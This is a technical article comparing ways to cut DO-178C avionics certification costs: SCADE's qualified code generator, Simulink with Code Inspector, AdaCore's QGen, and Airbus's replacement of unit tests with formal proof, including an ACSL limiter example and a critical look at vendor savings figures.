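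For low-level tests, Ansys' argument relies on a DO-178C rule that also applies to handwritten C. If tests based on high-level requirements already achieve the required coverage, the team need not repeat them at the lower level. SCADE lets the team measure early how much of the design the high-level tests cover, while the software is still running on a desktop computer. The team then runs the same cases on the target. For example, if the spoiler tests hold the wheel load for two cycles, then for three, and then release it, they will exercise most of the Confirmator, and the team need not write separate tests for it.

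This works less well for general-purpose parts. A library block such as a limiter or an integrator usually doesn't correspond to any of the aircraft's high-level requirements. Ansys therefore advises teams to write separate requirements for each block and test the block against them once, including with abnormal inputs. Applications built from such blocks then need less robustness testing. If the blocks do not handle abnormal inputs safely, the team must analyse the robustness of the whole application.

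The structural coverage objective still applies, but the team can meet it without measuring coverage of the code. Because KCG's translation is regular, complete model coverage at the strictest setting implies complete MC/DC of the generated C, and the two less strict settings imply decision and statement coverage respectively. This holds only if the team measured the model with the same options it used to generate the code. The tool also warns about constructs that lead to unreachable code, and the team must justify those individually. The coverage tool comes with evidence for TQL-4 because its result also replaces other verification work.

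The vendor now claims less than it once did. Camus and Dion marked 11 objectives as "eliminated": the six source-code reviews, the coverage of low-level requirements, the three kinds of structural coverage, and the check that low-level requirements are verifiable. In the 2023 handbook, qualification still meets only the six review objectives, two or three of them with conditions. Camus and Dion had already proposed model coverage, while pointing out that nothing required it, and DO-331 now requires it.

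#### What the team still has to do

The model needs all the scrutiny that low-level requirements normally get. DO-331 has 13 objectives for design, plus the three for simulation. Automatic checks find missing definitions, mismatched types and uninitialised values, but people have to judge whether the model meets the high-level requirements, by reviewing it and choosing the simulation cases.

The compiler comes after KCG and has no qualification. Ansys sells a kit with a representative sample of generated C, and the user compiles and runs this on the target to see whether the compiler handles each pattern correctly. At level A, the user can analyse the same sample for object code that does not trace to source. The approach depends on KCG's narrow range of patterns. Its weakness is that a compiler may treat a pattern correctly in the sample and wrongly in some combination that the sample lacks.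 The tests of the complete application on the target are then the remaining chance to notice. (CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, removes most of this problem.)

Ansys estimates that SCADE suits 60% to 90% of embedded software, and considers it less suitable for hardware drivers, interrupt handlers and data encoding. The team writes the rest by hand and verifies it in the usual way.

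### The claimed savings

Camus and Dion estimate that SCADE cuts costs by 50% compared with traditional development. Most of this saving depends on qualifying the code generator. They estimate that an unqualified generator, used only to avoid typing the code, saves about 15%, or 20% if the low-level requirements change. They argue that a qualified generator reduces the cost of producing object code and verifying it against the model almost to zero.

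Camus and Dion's cost chart shows potential savings on a "typical project" and covers only the part of the application that suits SCADE. It omits licences, training and the user's share of the qualification work. If cost is proportional to the amount of code, halving the cost of 60% to 90% of the software would save 30% to 45% overall. They also say, without giving a source, that 10,000 lines of level B software take 16 person-years on average. If SCADE suited 70% of such a program and halved the effort for that part, the total would fall to a little over 10 person-years.

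Camus and Dion were selling SCADE, and their rough estimates of its savings are not all consistent. They credit its checking tools with cutting verification cost by 20% even without qualification, and they say verification can take up to 80% of the budget at level A. At 80%, that cut would save 16% of the total budget, which is more than the 15% they estimate for using the generator unqualified, even before counting any saving on coding. Perhaps the chart defines verification more narrowly.

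The white paper also reports results from two customers. Eurocopter, the helicopter manufacturer, used SCADE with SFIM, an equipment supplier, for the autopilots of its EC135 and EC155. KCG or one of its predecessors generated 90% of the code, development took half as long as for an equivalent hand-coded system, and the European authorities certified the equipment at level A. Camus and Dion do not say who measured the time or which system was used for comparison.

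At Airbus, KCG produced 70% of the code for a secondary flight-control computer on the A340-500, and nobody found a coding error in that part. Camus and Dion also say that KCG "has shown the same efficiency" as the generator Airbus had built for itself before it adopted SCADE, but they give no efficiency figures for KCG. With the earlier generator, they report, Airbus measured a 50% reduction in development cost and made changes three to four times faster than with manual coding. They take those figures from a 1998 conference paper by François Pilarski on formal methods at Aerospatiale, Airbus's French partner.

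| Claimed saving | Whose figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 15–20% of cost, generator unqualified | Vendor's estimate, 2003 | Traditional development of a "typical project" |
| 50% of cost, generator qualified | Vendor's estimate, 2003 | Traditional development |
| 50% of development time, Eurocopter autopilots | Vendor's report, 2003; measurer not named | Manual coding of an equivalent system |
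| 50% of development cost, changes 3–4 times faster | Airbus, on its in-house generator, 1998 | Manual coding |

Only the Airbus row is attributed to a user's own measurements. It is reasonable evidence that generating code from diagrams can halve development cost at a company with years of practice, but weaker evidence of what a new SCADE customer would save. The similarity of the three 50% figures shouldn't count for much, since the same white paper reported all of them.

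The vendor's later material is vaguer. Dion said in 2013 that qualification "drastically" reduces low-level testing, but gave no number. In his slides he claimed more than 250 customers, including Boeing and the helicopter-engine maker Turbomeca, but gave no cost figure for any of them. In *Alternative DO-178C Verification Workflow for Enhanced Productivity* (2025), Xavier Dormoy and Dion propose generating low-level tests automatically and promise a "significant reduction of effort", but their abstract gives no percentage. The idea still merited a paper 22 years after the white paper, which suggests that low-level tests had remained a real expense for SCADE users.

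Tests generated from a model can satisfy DO-178C's rule that tests must come from requirements, because a design model contains the low-level requirements. For the Confirmator, a tool could generate a test with three loaded cycles followed by an unloaded one, and predict the output for each. Such tests can expose faults in the compiler or the hardware, but they cannot show that the model is right. If the engineer had typed "greater than" instead of "at least" in the model, the tool would predict confirmation after four cycles and the test would still pass.

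Because an aircraft's software changes often, the faster changes may be worth more than the initial saving. If the engineers add the wheel-speed condition to the spoiler rule, with SCADE they still revise the high-level requirements, edit and review the model, extend the simulation cases and repeat the tests on the target. They do not rewrite or review the C code, and they need new low-level tests only where the high-level tests don't cover part of the model.

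### Where the effort and the errors go

Camus and Dion partly concede that SCADE moves work into modelling instead of removing it. Their estimate assumes no saving on requirements and design, because a SCADE model contains more detail than a traditional design document and engineers prepare more test cases during simulation. A diagram detailed enough to generate all the code is in effect a program, and reviewing it takes the same kind of attention as reviewing code. But engineers write and check only the model, instead of both a low-level description and hand-written code as in the older process. SCADE saves money if the model costs less than the two together. This is more likely for control laws, which engineers draw as block diagrams anyway, than for a communication driver.

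A more serious worry is that KCG reproduces mistakes in the model. If the model specifies 30 cycles where the requirement specifies three, the generated code will use 30. The finding that Airbus's generated code had no coding errors does not cover such mistakes. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues observed that errors in fielded avionics tend to lie in the requirements, and qualified generation does not directly address those errors. Generating the code automatically also removes a chance to catch them, because a programmer who turns a low-level requirement into C sometimes notices that it makes no sense and asks about it.

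SCADE lets engineers simulate the software's behaviour before any hardware exists, which Eurocopter valued as a way of getting better-validated specifications. SCADE also includes Design Verifier, which searches all possible behaviours of a model for a violation of a stated property, such as a command to retract the landing gear while the aircraft is on the ground. Ansys presents Design Verifier only as an additional check because it is not qualified. Both methods depend on engineers choosing the right scenarios to simulate or properties to check. For example, simulating a landing with a single clean touchdown would not reveal that a bouncing wheel keeps resetting the Confirmator and delays the spoilers.

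The last difficulty is dependence on one supplier. A KCG user receives the qualification plan, the operational requirements and the accomplishment summary, but the design, the source code and the detailed test results stay at the vendor's premises, where the authorities can inspect them. The user therefore cannot repair and requalify KCG alone. Users also need the vendor's regular reports of known defects to judge whether a fault affects their aircraft. A customer who wanted to stop using KCG could keep the generated C, which is readable and follows the language standard, and maintain it by hand, but from the first manual change, the altered code would need the reviews, low-level tests and coverage measurements that KCG had made unnecessary.

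## Simulink: an unqualified code generator with qualified checkers

A team can also save money with models without qualifying its code generator. Instead, it qualifies a cheaper tool that compares the generated code with the model every time code is generated. MathWorks supports this approach for Simulink, its environment for designing control systems as block diagrams. Embedded Coder turns the diagrams into C, and MathWorks' *Flight Code Generation for Aerospace Systems* claims that millions of lines of this code are in aircraft equipment.

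Erkkinen and Potter, who both worked at MathWorks, explain the commercial reasons in *Model-Based Design for DO-178B with Qualified Tools* (2009). Vendors sold qualification kits for many verification tools but few development tools, because the evidence required for a development tool was so demanding. No commercial C compiler had a kit, and an aircraft manufacturer they cite gave reasons that included complexity and unclear benefits. MathWorks still follows the same policy. Its *Products Supported by DO Qualification Kit*, which covers releases up to R2026b, lists only verification tools and does not include Embedded Coder.

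### How Simulink Code Inspector works

MathWorks (2011) launched Simulink Code Inspector to replace the line-by-line review of generated code. According to the vendor's own product page, *Simulink Code Inspector*, the tool builds its representation of the model independently of the code generation process. If both tools used the same routine to interpret a block, a fault in that routine would produce wrong code and also cause the inspector to miss the error.

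A MathWorks patent gives more detail on how such a checker can work. Conrad, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Using intermediate representations to verify computer-executable code generated from a model*, describe these steps:

- The checker converts the model into a list of blocks and connections, or into a graph of which values depend on which.
- It converts the C code into a tree of statements and operators, or into a similar graph.
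- It rewrites both into a standard form, so that differences in wording disappear.
- It matches the two, and reports anything left over on either side.

The simple Confirmator, which accepts a wheel signal after three cycles, would need four main blocks in Simulink. One stores the last count, one increments it, a switch chooses between the new count and zero, and one compares the count with the threshold. The C line `count = signal ? count + 1 : 0;` implements the first three, so the checker has to match three blocks to one statement. The check would pass if the generator wrote the comparison as `threshold <= count` instead of `count >= threshold`, because both have the same standard form, but it would fail if the generator wrote `count > threshold`.

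The checker also works from the code back to the model. MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* (2017) says the tool flags missing, incorrect and extra code, and points to the relevant line and model element. For example, a line that sets the Confirmator's output to true in some maintenance mode would match no block, and tests might never trigger it. MathWorks' *What can Simulink Code Inspector do for you?* (2014) argues for inspection because rerunning the model's tests on the target does not necessarily prove that the code contains nothing unintended.

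A checker can hide a fault when it rewrites expressions into a standard form. It can safely treat "less than" and "not greater than or equal to" as the same for whole numbers. If it did so for floating-point numbers, it would miss the spoiler function's not-a-number fault in every model.

#### Models it cannot match

Optimisation makes matching harder because a generator may remove a block or merge several into one statement. Conrad and colleagues note that the checker may need to know which kinds of optimisation to expect. Code Inspector limits the problem by supporting only parts of Simulink, its state-machine notation Stateflow and the MATLAB programming language. A compatibility check identifies unsupported features before inspection starts.

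Users run into these limits. In MathWorks' *Code Inspector shows the code is Partially processed/ Unable to process*, a support exchange from 2018, a small model failed because it contained unsupported MATLAB code. A 2025 reply in MathWorks' *Code inspector not able to verify the state flow model* advises another user to change the modelling pattern because the tool doesn't support every Stateflow object. In the patent's partial remedy, the checker treats an unsupported block as a black box, checks its interfaces and leaves the contents for a person to review.

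#### The reviews it replaces

Code Inspector can take over three of the six source-code reviews: compliance with the low-level requirements, compliance with the architecture, and traceability. Other tools do part of the rest. Polyspace Bug Finder checks the code against a coding standard, and Polyspace Code Prover can prove that some run-time errors cannot occur. If the team claims credit only for the reviews that a tool automates, TQL-5 is enough.

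*Get Confidence In Generated Code*, a guide from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), points out that a tool comparing source code with a model cannot detect compiler defects. It describes back-to-back testing as another check, in which engineers run the same inputs through the simulated model and the compiled code and compare the results. Inspection covers all the source code, including lines that no test reaches, while back-to-back tests on the target also exercise the compiler and the processor. A team needs both, so the savings from Code Inspector are mainly in code review.

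### The Munich process

In *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (2020), Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, describe a complete process they built around these tools. They wanted to help air-taxi and drone start-ups that have few staff and little experience of certification. They rated every objective for importance, ease of automation and reuse across projects, and chose a subset by consensus. They aimed for quality similar to level C, with a way to reach full compliance later without redoing much of the work.

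Engineers write the system requirements as text and build the Simulink design model directly from them, which is one of the arrangements DO-331 allows. Embedded Coder generates the C code for the aircraft functions. Programmers write the scheduling and hardware interface code by hand and expect to reuse it on other projects with the same hardware.

| Work | Tools | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
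| Requirements and trace links | Polarion; SimPol, built in-house | Write the requirements and make the links |
| Checks on the model | Simulink Check, Simulink Design Verifier | Check the modelling rules that the tools cannot |
| Simulation and coverage | Simulink Test, Simulink Coverage | Write test cases from the requirements |
| Code against model | Simulink Code Inspector | Resolve mismatches |
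| Faults and coding standard | Polyspace Bug Finder and Code Prover | Judge the warnings |
| Tests on the target computer | Simulink Test, linked to a real-time simulator | Set up the hardware and the link |

Another in-house tool, mrails, runs most of these checks. It keeps a graph of which reports and test results depend on which models and requirements. If an engineer adds the wheel-speed condition to the spoiler model, mrails can identify the results that are out of date and regenerate only those. The version-control server blocks the merge if a test fails.

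The team also reuses the test cases it wrote for the simulated model by running them on the flight computer, with a network link carrying the inputs and outputs. It doesn't have to write a second set of tests or trace them to the requirements.

Dmitriev and colleagues left out some of the manual work. Their tools checked that every requirement had its links, but nobody checked that the links were right, so a test linked to the wrong requirement would count as complete. For the handwritten software, they skipped the requirement reviews that tools couldn't automate. They also left out the stricter form of configuration control and all dealings with a certification authority. For quality assurance, they only tracked whether planned activities were complete.

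#### The example and the 50% figure

The example was an experimental system that lets a pilot disconnect the autopilot. When either pilot presses a button, the system must release a clutch within 100 milliseconds. Two independent channels do the same processing, so that a single failure does not disable the function. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the system because it was simple enough to take from aircraft requirements to hardware tests with limited resources.

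They estimate that development took about 50% less effort than is typical for level C software from a team without certification experience. They base the estimate on a rate of about 30 lines of code per person per day, against an industry figure of about 15 from a 2009 Rockwell Collins report on radio platforms. They do not give the total number of lines or the hours worked, and no second team built the same system in the traditional way.

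The comparison probably overstates the productivity of the process. The figure of 15 lines includes the verification, documentation and other work that certification requires, some of which the Munich team omitted. The figure of 30 covers only the generated part of the software. Lines of code are also a poor measure here, because a generator that uses more lines than a programmer would for the same function raises the daily rate without adding functionality. Dmitriev and colleagues left the cost of the remaining work for full certification to a later study. They also don't separate Code Inspector's contribution from that of simulation, test reuse or the omitted reviews.

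Tests of the compiled code found no bugs in the generated part, and static analysis found no defects, only 21 advisory warnings about coding style. But the later tests reused the simulation cases, so although they could detect differences in behavior between the code and the model, they were unlikely to expose a mistake in the model that those cases had already missed.

The case is therefore good evidence that a small team can connect these tools and automate most routine checks, but it only weakly supports a 50% saving on a certified product. MathWorks' claim that aerospace companies save 40% per line of code has even less support, since it comes from a marketing page that gives no method or baseline.

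### QGen, a generator built for qualification

AdaCore, best known for its Ada compilers, set out to give Simulink users the equivalent of KCG. Its generator, QGen, turns Simulink and Stateflow models into C or into SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal verification. When Electronic Specifier covered version 1.0 in March 2015, the qualification material was still to come. New Electronics reported AdaCore as saying that, with TQL-1 qualification, the generated code would need no reviews, low-level requirements or tests of its own.

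QGen also restricts the model. AdaCore's *QGen Constraints on Input Models* limits lookup tables to two dimensions and rules out matrix inversion in the product block. For a MATLAB function, QGen generates only a call to a wrapper, which the user must complete. It does not support a delay block with an external reset, so an engineer who had drawn the Confirmator with one would have to redraw it with a switch. The block that merges signals has a more serious constraint. If its inputs come from the same subsystem, the generated C may behave differently from the Simulink model unless the user applies a workaround.

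AdaCore also has to keep up with a language that another company controls. According to AdaCore's documentation, Simulink changed the meaning of its remainder functions, so that `mod(4,-4)` gave -4 in release 2011b but gives 0 in later releases. QGen follows the newer meaning.

It is unclear whether AdaCore has finished qualifying QGen. In July 2021 the company announced that Collins Aerospace had selected QGen and a "TQL-1 Enterprise Qualification Package" for its Perigon flight-control computer. *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation*, an undated AdaCore white paper by Taft, mentions this selection and says the company is "currently in the process" of qualifying the generator at TQL-1. The same paper credits the "TQL-1 release" with saving Collins thousands of hours, which is best read as a forecast. AdaCore does not appear to have since announced that it completed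 the qualification or withdrew the product, and QGen's documentation was still online in January 2026. A prospective customer should ask AdaCore for the completed evidence before planning on TQL-1 credit.

### The two routes side by side

| | Qualified generator | Unqualified generator with Code Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification level, level A software | TQL-1 for the generator (KCG; QGen's aim) | None for the generator; TQL-5 for the checker if it replaces only code reviews |
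| Modelling restrictions | The Scade language, or QGen's subset of Simulink | Code Inspector's subset; people review the code for anything outside it |
| Cost of a generator update | The vendor requalifies the generator; projects may stay on an old version | No requalification of the generator; the team regenerates and reinspects the code, and requalifies the checker if that changes too |
| Low-level testing | KCG users can reuse high-level tests and infer code coverage from model coverage | The generator earns no reduction; the team can reuse simulation cases but measures coverage on the code |
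| Who does the work | Mostly the vendor, which spreads the cost over its customers | The vendor supplies the checker's kit; the project team handles mismatches and tests |

The least obvious difference is in how teams update their tools. Taft describes companies whose projects are each stuck on a different old version of a tool because requalifying a newer one costs too much. AdaCore offers a company-wide licence with an annual update to address this. A Simulink team can change Embedded Coder without requalifying it, but Code Inspector must still recognise the new code, so the team may have to update both tools together and repeat the checker's TQL-5 qualification.

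The qualified generator saves more on each project because it reduces testing as well as code review. The Simulink route suits a company that already has many Simulink models, or one that wants to change tools often. It relies on less evidence about how the vendor built the tools, since TQL-5 requires none. The remaining tests provide some protection, because a translation error reaches the aircraft only if both Code Inspector and the tests miss it.

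### When checking the output is cheaper

The general principle is to let an untrusted tool produce the result and qualify a checker that examines it. This saves money only if there is a simple check that is also sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong result.

Checking a code generator's output can be much easier than producing it. A generator may need a complicated method to find an efficient order for a thousand blocks, but a checker can confirm in one pass through the list that no block runs before its inputs are ready. The check doesn't depend on how the generator found the order.

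Using a qualified checker is cheaper than using a qualified code generator when q + nc is less than Q, where q is the cost of qualifying the checker, n is the number of times the project generates code, c is the cost of people's time for each check, and Q is what the user would pay towards a qualified code generator. This assumes that both routes leave the same testing to do. If the checker route leaves more, the cost of the extra tests has to be added to q + nc.

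False alarms raise c. Suppose a project has 2,000 blocks, the checker fails to match 1% of them, and an engineer needs half an hour to examine each mismatch. That is 10 hours for every version of the code, or 500 hours over 50 versions if nobody can reuse the earlier reviews. A checker that handled more optimisations would raise fewer alarms, but it would also be more complicated and harder to trust.

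Many steps in DO-178C have no such check. Code Inspector can compare C with a Simulink model because both have a structure that a program can analyse. It cannot check whether a three-cycle delay is what the engineers meant by "the aircraft is on the ground". Someone still has to review the model or write the requirement precisely enough for a program to check the model against it.

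## Airbus: mathematical proof in place of unit tests

Airbus has written requirements this precise for the smallest pieces of its flight software. Since 2002, its engineers have stated what some C functions must do as logical formulas and used a tool to prove that each function complies. Airbus calls the method unit proof because it replaces unit testing, in which engineers test one function at a time. The rules for claiming credit for such proofs are now in DO-333, the formal methods supplement. Joyce lists Hervé Delseny of Airbus as a member of the subgroup that drafted it.

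### What counts as a proof

DO-333 recognises three classes of formal analysis, which Brown and colleagues describe:

- Deductive methods build a mathematical argument that a program or model has a stated property, usually with the help of a theorem prover. Finding the argument can be hard or even impossible, but checking a finished one is usually trivial.
- Model checking explores every possible behaviour of a model. If the property fails, the tool produces a counterexample that shows how. If the model is too complex, the tool may never reach an answer.
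- Abstract interpretation computes with approximations, such as ranges in place of exact values. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 11, whatever x is. The approximation includes everything the program can do, but it may also include things the program cannot do, and these cause false alarms.

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which engineers at Rockwell Collins wrote, apply one method from each class to the same flight guidance system.

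An analysis in any of these classes must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property may be false. A bug-finder that catches 95% of errors is useful, but it doesn't qualify as formal analysis because an empty report from it doesn't prove that the code has no errors. A sound tool can still raise false alarms or fail to reach a conclusion, which takes engineers time to resolve but doesn't hide an error.

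The applicant must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. If a proof assumes that a sensor never reads above 100, someone must show why it can't. People must also review the translation from English into logic, because a tool can prove that code matches a formula but not that the formula matches what the engineers meant. The applicant can prove some requirements and test the rest.

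### A contract for a limiter

A limiter keeps a value x between two bounds, lo and hi, for example to stop a control surface from moving too far. It returns lo if x is less than lo, hi if x is greater than hi, and x otherwise. In the C code below, the low-level requirement is written above the function as a function contract in ACSL, the contract language of Frama-C, an open-source platform for analysing C programs.

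```
/*@ requires lo <= hi;
    assigns \nothing;
    behavior below:
      assumes x < lo;
      ensures \result == lo;
    behavior above:
      assumes x > hi;
      ensures \result == hi;
    behavior within:
      assumes lo <= x && x <= hi;
      ensures \result == x;
    complete behaviors;
    disjoint behaviors; */
int limit(int x, int lo, int hi)
{
    if (x < lo) return lo;
    if (x > hi) return hi;
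    return x;
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which the caller must guarantee. Each behaviour gives a condition on the inputs and the result the function must return when that condition holds. The "assigns" line forbids the function from changing any variable outside itself. The last two lines make the tool check that the three behaviours cover every permitted input and never overlap.

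Without the precondition lo ≤ hi, the cases would overlap. If a caller passed lo = 10, hi = 0 and x = 5, x would be both below lo and above hi, so the contract would require the result to be both 10 and 0, which no function could satisfy. The precondition prevents this, because x can be both below lo and above hi only if lo is greater than hi. The cases are complete even without the precondition, since any x that is neither below lo nor above hi lies between them.

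#### The proof

The tool works backwards through the code from the required results to find what must be true at the start for those results to follow. Computer scientists call this the weakest precondition. For the limiter, the proof breaks down into nine small claims, because each of the three paths through the code must satisfy three cases.

| Path through the code | Case "below" (x < lo) | Case "above" (x > hi) | Case "within" (lo ≤ x ≤ hi) |
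|---|---|---|---|
| x < lo, returns lo | lo = lo | Cannot arise, because lo ≤ hi | Cannot arise |
| x ≥ lo and x > hi, returns hi | Cannot arise | hi = hi | Cannot arise |
| x ≥ lo and x ≤ hi, returns x | Cannot arise | Cannot arise | x = x |

Only one of the nine claims relies on the precondition. In the other five impossible combinations, the path and the case contradict each other directly. A theorem prover proves claims like these automatically.

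#### The tests it replaces

A tester working from the same requirement might set the bounds to 0 and 10 and test x = 5, −3 and 12, then x = 0 and 10, and then a case where both bounds are 7. The first three tests achieve MC/DC because each decision in the code has only one condition. But if the three inputs are 32-bit integers, they have about 8 × 10^28 combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 2.5 trillion years. The nine claims cover every combination that the precondition allows.

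A proof can also miss a fault if one of its assumptions is false. If the programmer had written the first comparison as `x - lo < 0`, which is equivalent to `x < lo` in ordinary arithmetic, all six tests would pass. But if x is −2 billion and lo is 1 billion, the difference does not fit in a 32-bit integer. On most processors it wraps round to a positive number, and the function returns −2 billion unchanged. Airbus's proof tool would accept this version, because its proofs are based on the assumption that arithmetic never overflows. Brahmi and colleagues explain that Airbus justifies this assumption with a separate tool, Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation to prove that run-time errors such as overflow cannot occur.

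A floating-point limiter has a similar gap. A not-a-number value fails the comparisons with both the upper and lower limits, so the function returns it unchanged. A proof that treats floating-point values as real numbers can't reveal this, because not-a-number is not a real number. The team would have to exclude such values by other means.

DO-178C also requires software to handle abnormal inputs, but the precondition excludes lo > hi, so the contract doesn't specify what the code should do then. The team can either add a fourth case to the contract and the code or show that no caller passes the bounds in the wrong order.

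### What replaces structural coverage

An applicant who replaces tests with proofs must still look for the kinds of gap that structural coverage analysis exposes. DO-333 sets four activities for this, which Moy and Ledinot explain:

- **Every requirement verified.** The team shows that it has proved each requirement and justified each assumption.
- **Requirements complete.** Every input condition must have a specified output, and every output must have specified input conditions. A tool can check that the limiter's three cases cover all inputs, and a reviewer checks the rest. Neither check would reveal that the limiter should also have warned the pilot when it cut a command.
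- **No unintended data flow.** The limiter's result may depend only on x, lo and hi. If the programmer had made the function count its calls in a shared variable, the result would still be right, but an analysis of the data flow would report the extra write.
- **No extraneous code.** Someone looks for code that traces to no requirement.

A person has to search for extraneous code. For example, a programmer might put `if (lo > hi) return 0;` at the top of the limiter. The precondition rules out lo > hi, so the line is unreachable under the proof's assumptions, and the proof succeeds whatever the line does. Under the older process, coverage analysis would have shown that no test reached it.

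A tool could find some lines like this, but no program can decide for every other program whether a given line can ever run. Flagging every doubtful line would produce too many false alarms to be useful, while a tool that flagged fewer would miss some extraneous code and so be unsound. DO-333 therefore calls for "review or analysis (other than formal)". At Airbus, an independent reviewer reads the source code looking for unreachable code. This is a narrower task than an ordinary code review, because the proof and the data-flow check already account for everything that can run.

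In the draft that Brown and colleagues described, an applicant that could not show its requirements were complete had to go back to structural coverage analysis, which means running tests.

### Caveat on the A380

Airbus adopted unit proof about a decade before DO-333 existed. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues write in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that formal tools moved from research to project teams in 2001. Caveat, a proof tool for C, went into use in 2002. Airbus used it to replace some testing of parts of the critical software on the A380, and later on the A400M military aircraft and the A350.

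According to Moy and Ledinot, the process for each function begins during detailed design, when an engineer writes the contract, including which inputs each output may depend on. A programmer then writes the C code. An engineer sets up the proof environment, and the tool extracts the flow of data and control from the code so that the engineer can compare it with the design. The tool then attempts the proof, and the engineer examines whatever it could not settle.

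Under DO-178B, Airbus had to present unit proof to the authorities as an alternative method of compliance. Coverage was difficult to show because a proof covers every input for a given property, but doesn't show that the properties describe everything the code does. Airbus used further proofs and reviews to argue that each function's set of properties was complete. It also qualified Caveat as a verification tool by running it on representative cases with known answers. Souyris and colleagues expected the new standard to add a qualification criterion aimed at proof tools. They probably meant what became DO-178C's criterion 2, which covers tools whose results let a team drop other checks.

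Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, even with the extra checks, but they give no figure. They attribute the gain mainly to maintenance. If an engineer rewrites the limiter to run faster, the contract stays the same and the tool repeats the proof automatically. If the requirement changes, the engineer edits the contract and no one has to calculate new expected values. The claim is plausible and comes from people with direct experience, but one of them worked for Airbus, and they wrote the article to show that the method is worth using.

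#### What Airbus still tests

Unit proof examines each function in isolation, replacing the functions it calls with stubs. Suppose a designer wrongly believes that the limiter takes its upper bound first and writes the calling function's contract accordingly. Both functions could pass their own proofs and still fail when run together. Souyris and colleagues call such mistakes "design bugs". They were developing integration proof, which would cover a function together with everything it calls. Airbus wrote its high-level requirements informally, so it continued to verify the integrated software by testing.

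Souyris and colleagues give another reason for keeping tests. For a new aircraft, and especially for its flight controls, Airbus develops much of the hardware and software from scratch at the same time. Large test campaigns on the real computers therefore also find hardware faults early. A team that replaces thousands of unit tests with proof loses this check on the hardware. Souyris and colleagues don't estimate how many hardware faults the tests had found, so it is hard to weigh this loss against the savings.

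### From source code to machine code

The proof covers the C source code, not the object code that runs on the aircraft. Suppose a faulty compiler treats the numbers in the limiter's second comparison as unsigned, so that −3 becomes roughly 4.3 billion. Given an input of −3 and bounds of −5 and 10, the limiter should return −3, but the compiled function returns 10. The proof would still be valid for the source code, but a unit test on the target computer could have caught the fault. An applicant who drops unit tests therefore needs other evidence about the compiler.

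DO-333 calls for an analysis showing that properties proved on the source code still hold for the object code. For the programmes that used Caveat, Airbus examined the compiler's output and the effects of the compiler options it had chosen. Moy and Ledinot list several ways to make the analysis manageable. A team can ban C features that are hard to trace, choose compiler options that preserve the order of operations, and use traceability studies from the compiler's vendor.

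Souyris and colleagues considered two stronger approaches, either checking after every compilation that the machine code is equivalent to the source, or proving the compiler correct once, so that every program it compiles keeps its meaning. Airbus chose the second and began moving CompCert, a compiler with such a proof, into its projects. Brahmi and colleagues say this also lets Airbus avoid the level A analysis that traces object code back to source.

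### New Ways of Working

By 2018, Airbus had used proof on several products, but the effect on cost had been limited. Brahmi and colleagues attribute this to designs that were still informal, older test systems that did not fit with formal methods, and tools that did not work together. Engineers therefore spent a lot of effort preparing inputs for the proof tools, including contracts written by hand in the tool's own language.

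Airbus started an internal programme, New Ways of Working, to remove that effort. Its main goal was to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Engineers describe the software architecture in one purpose-built language, CoDDA, and the contract of each function in another, DCSL. Programs then generate most of what the later steps need. Frama-C replaced Caveat, which Brahmi and colleagues call obsolete. (Dassault Aviation has also used Frama-C, to analyse robustness.)

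Engineers can use the same DCSL contract for a proof or a test. For a proof, a compiler translates the contract into ACSL. Frama-C then turns the contract and the code into small claims, like the nine for the limiter, and the solver Alt-Ergo tries to prove them. For a test, the compiler writes a program that runs the function and evaluates the contract on the result, so a tester who enters x = 12, lo = 0 and hi = 10 doesn't have to write down that the answer should be 10. Each function in a project must be either proved or tested, and Airbus uses tests for assembly code and for C code that the prover can't handle.

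Unit proof also replaces the review of each proved function against its low-level requirement. Other tools check the code against the architecture and the coding standard.

#### Loops

Engineers still have to write some input for the prover, mainly a loop invariant for each loop, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. For a loop that finds the highest of 100 temperature readings, the invariant could be that the variable "highest" is at least as large as every reading examined so far. If that is true after every pass, then after the last one "highest" is at least as large as all 100 readings.

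No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop. Airbus engineers start from a shared library of hundreds of templates for common loops, and add to it when they meet new ones.

#### The 2018 figures

Brahmi and colleagues demonstrate the process on a driver for direct memory access hardware, which moves data without involving the processor. Their example function reports whether a transfer is still running, has failed or has finished. Its contract has three cases, like the limiter's, and also requires the function to read the hardware's status register exactly once, which can matter because reading a register may have side effects. Frama-C proved automatically that the function meets its contract.

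For the driver component, people wrote 22% of the design, code and verification data, and tools generated the other 78%, which Brahmi and colleagues round to 80%. They also say that unit proof can verify about 90% of the implementation, and that about 90% of the proofs are automatic once engineers have supplied the loop invariants. They document only the 80% figure in detail.

The 80% figure doesn't measure how much work was saved. The hand-written part includes the contracts and the code, which take the most thought, while much of the generated part consists of declarations that only the proof tool needs. For the example function, these declarations take up far more lines than the C code.

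Airbus was then using the process on two medium-sized projects. Brahmi and colleagues say they had no definite productivity measures but were "very confident" of a 50% gain in design and unit verification. They acknowledge missing the 75% target and suggest what might close the gap, including ready-made loop invariants and automatic checks on preconditions, some of which people still reviewed by hand. The 50% is therefore a forecast by the team that built the process, and it excludes the cost of high-level requirements and integration testing.

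#### Deployment by 2020

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering process in avionics* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reports on two years of use. About 60 developers had used the process on all three of Airbus's new in-house avionics software developments and had written 3,315 C functions and 230 assembly routines.

| Measure | 2018 paper | 2020 presentation |
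|---|---|---|
| Verified by proof | About 90% of the implementation | 98.5% of C functions |
| Proofs that people had to finish | About 10% of proofs | Some proofs in 75 functions (2.3%) |
| Functions needing loop invariants | Not given | 336 (10%) |
| Saving in design and unit verification | 50% expected, 75% the target | Not given |

The developers tested the remaining 1.5% of the C functions, about 50, instead of proving them. If they also tested all the assembly routines, they proved about 92% of all routines. (The slides list the assembly share as 0.65%, but the counts give 6.5%.) At least about 86% of the C functions went through the prover without a loop invariant or manual help. This is much stronger evidence than the single driver, because it covers thousands of functions that ordinary project developers wrote for real products.

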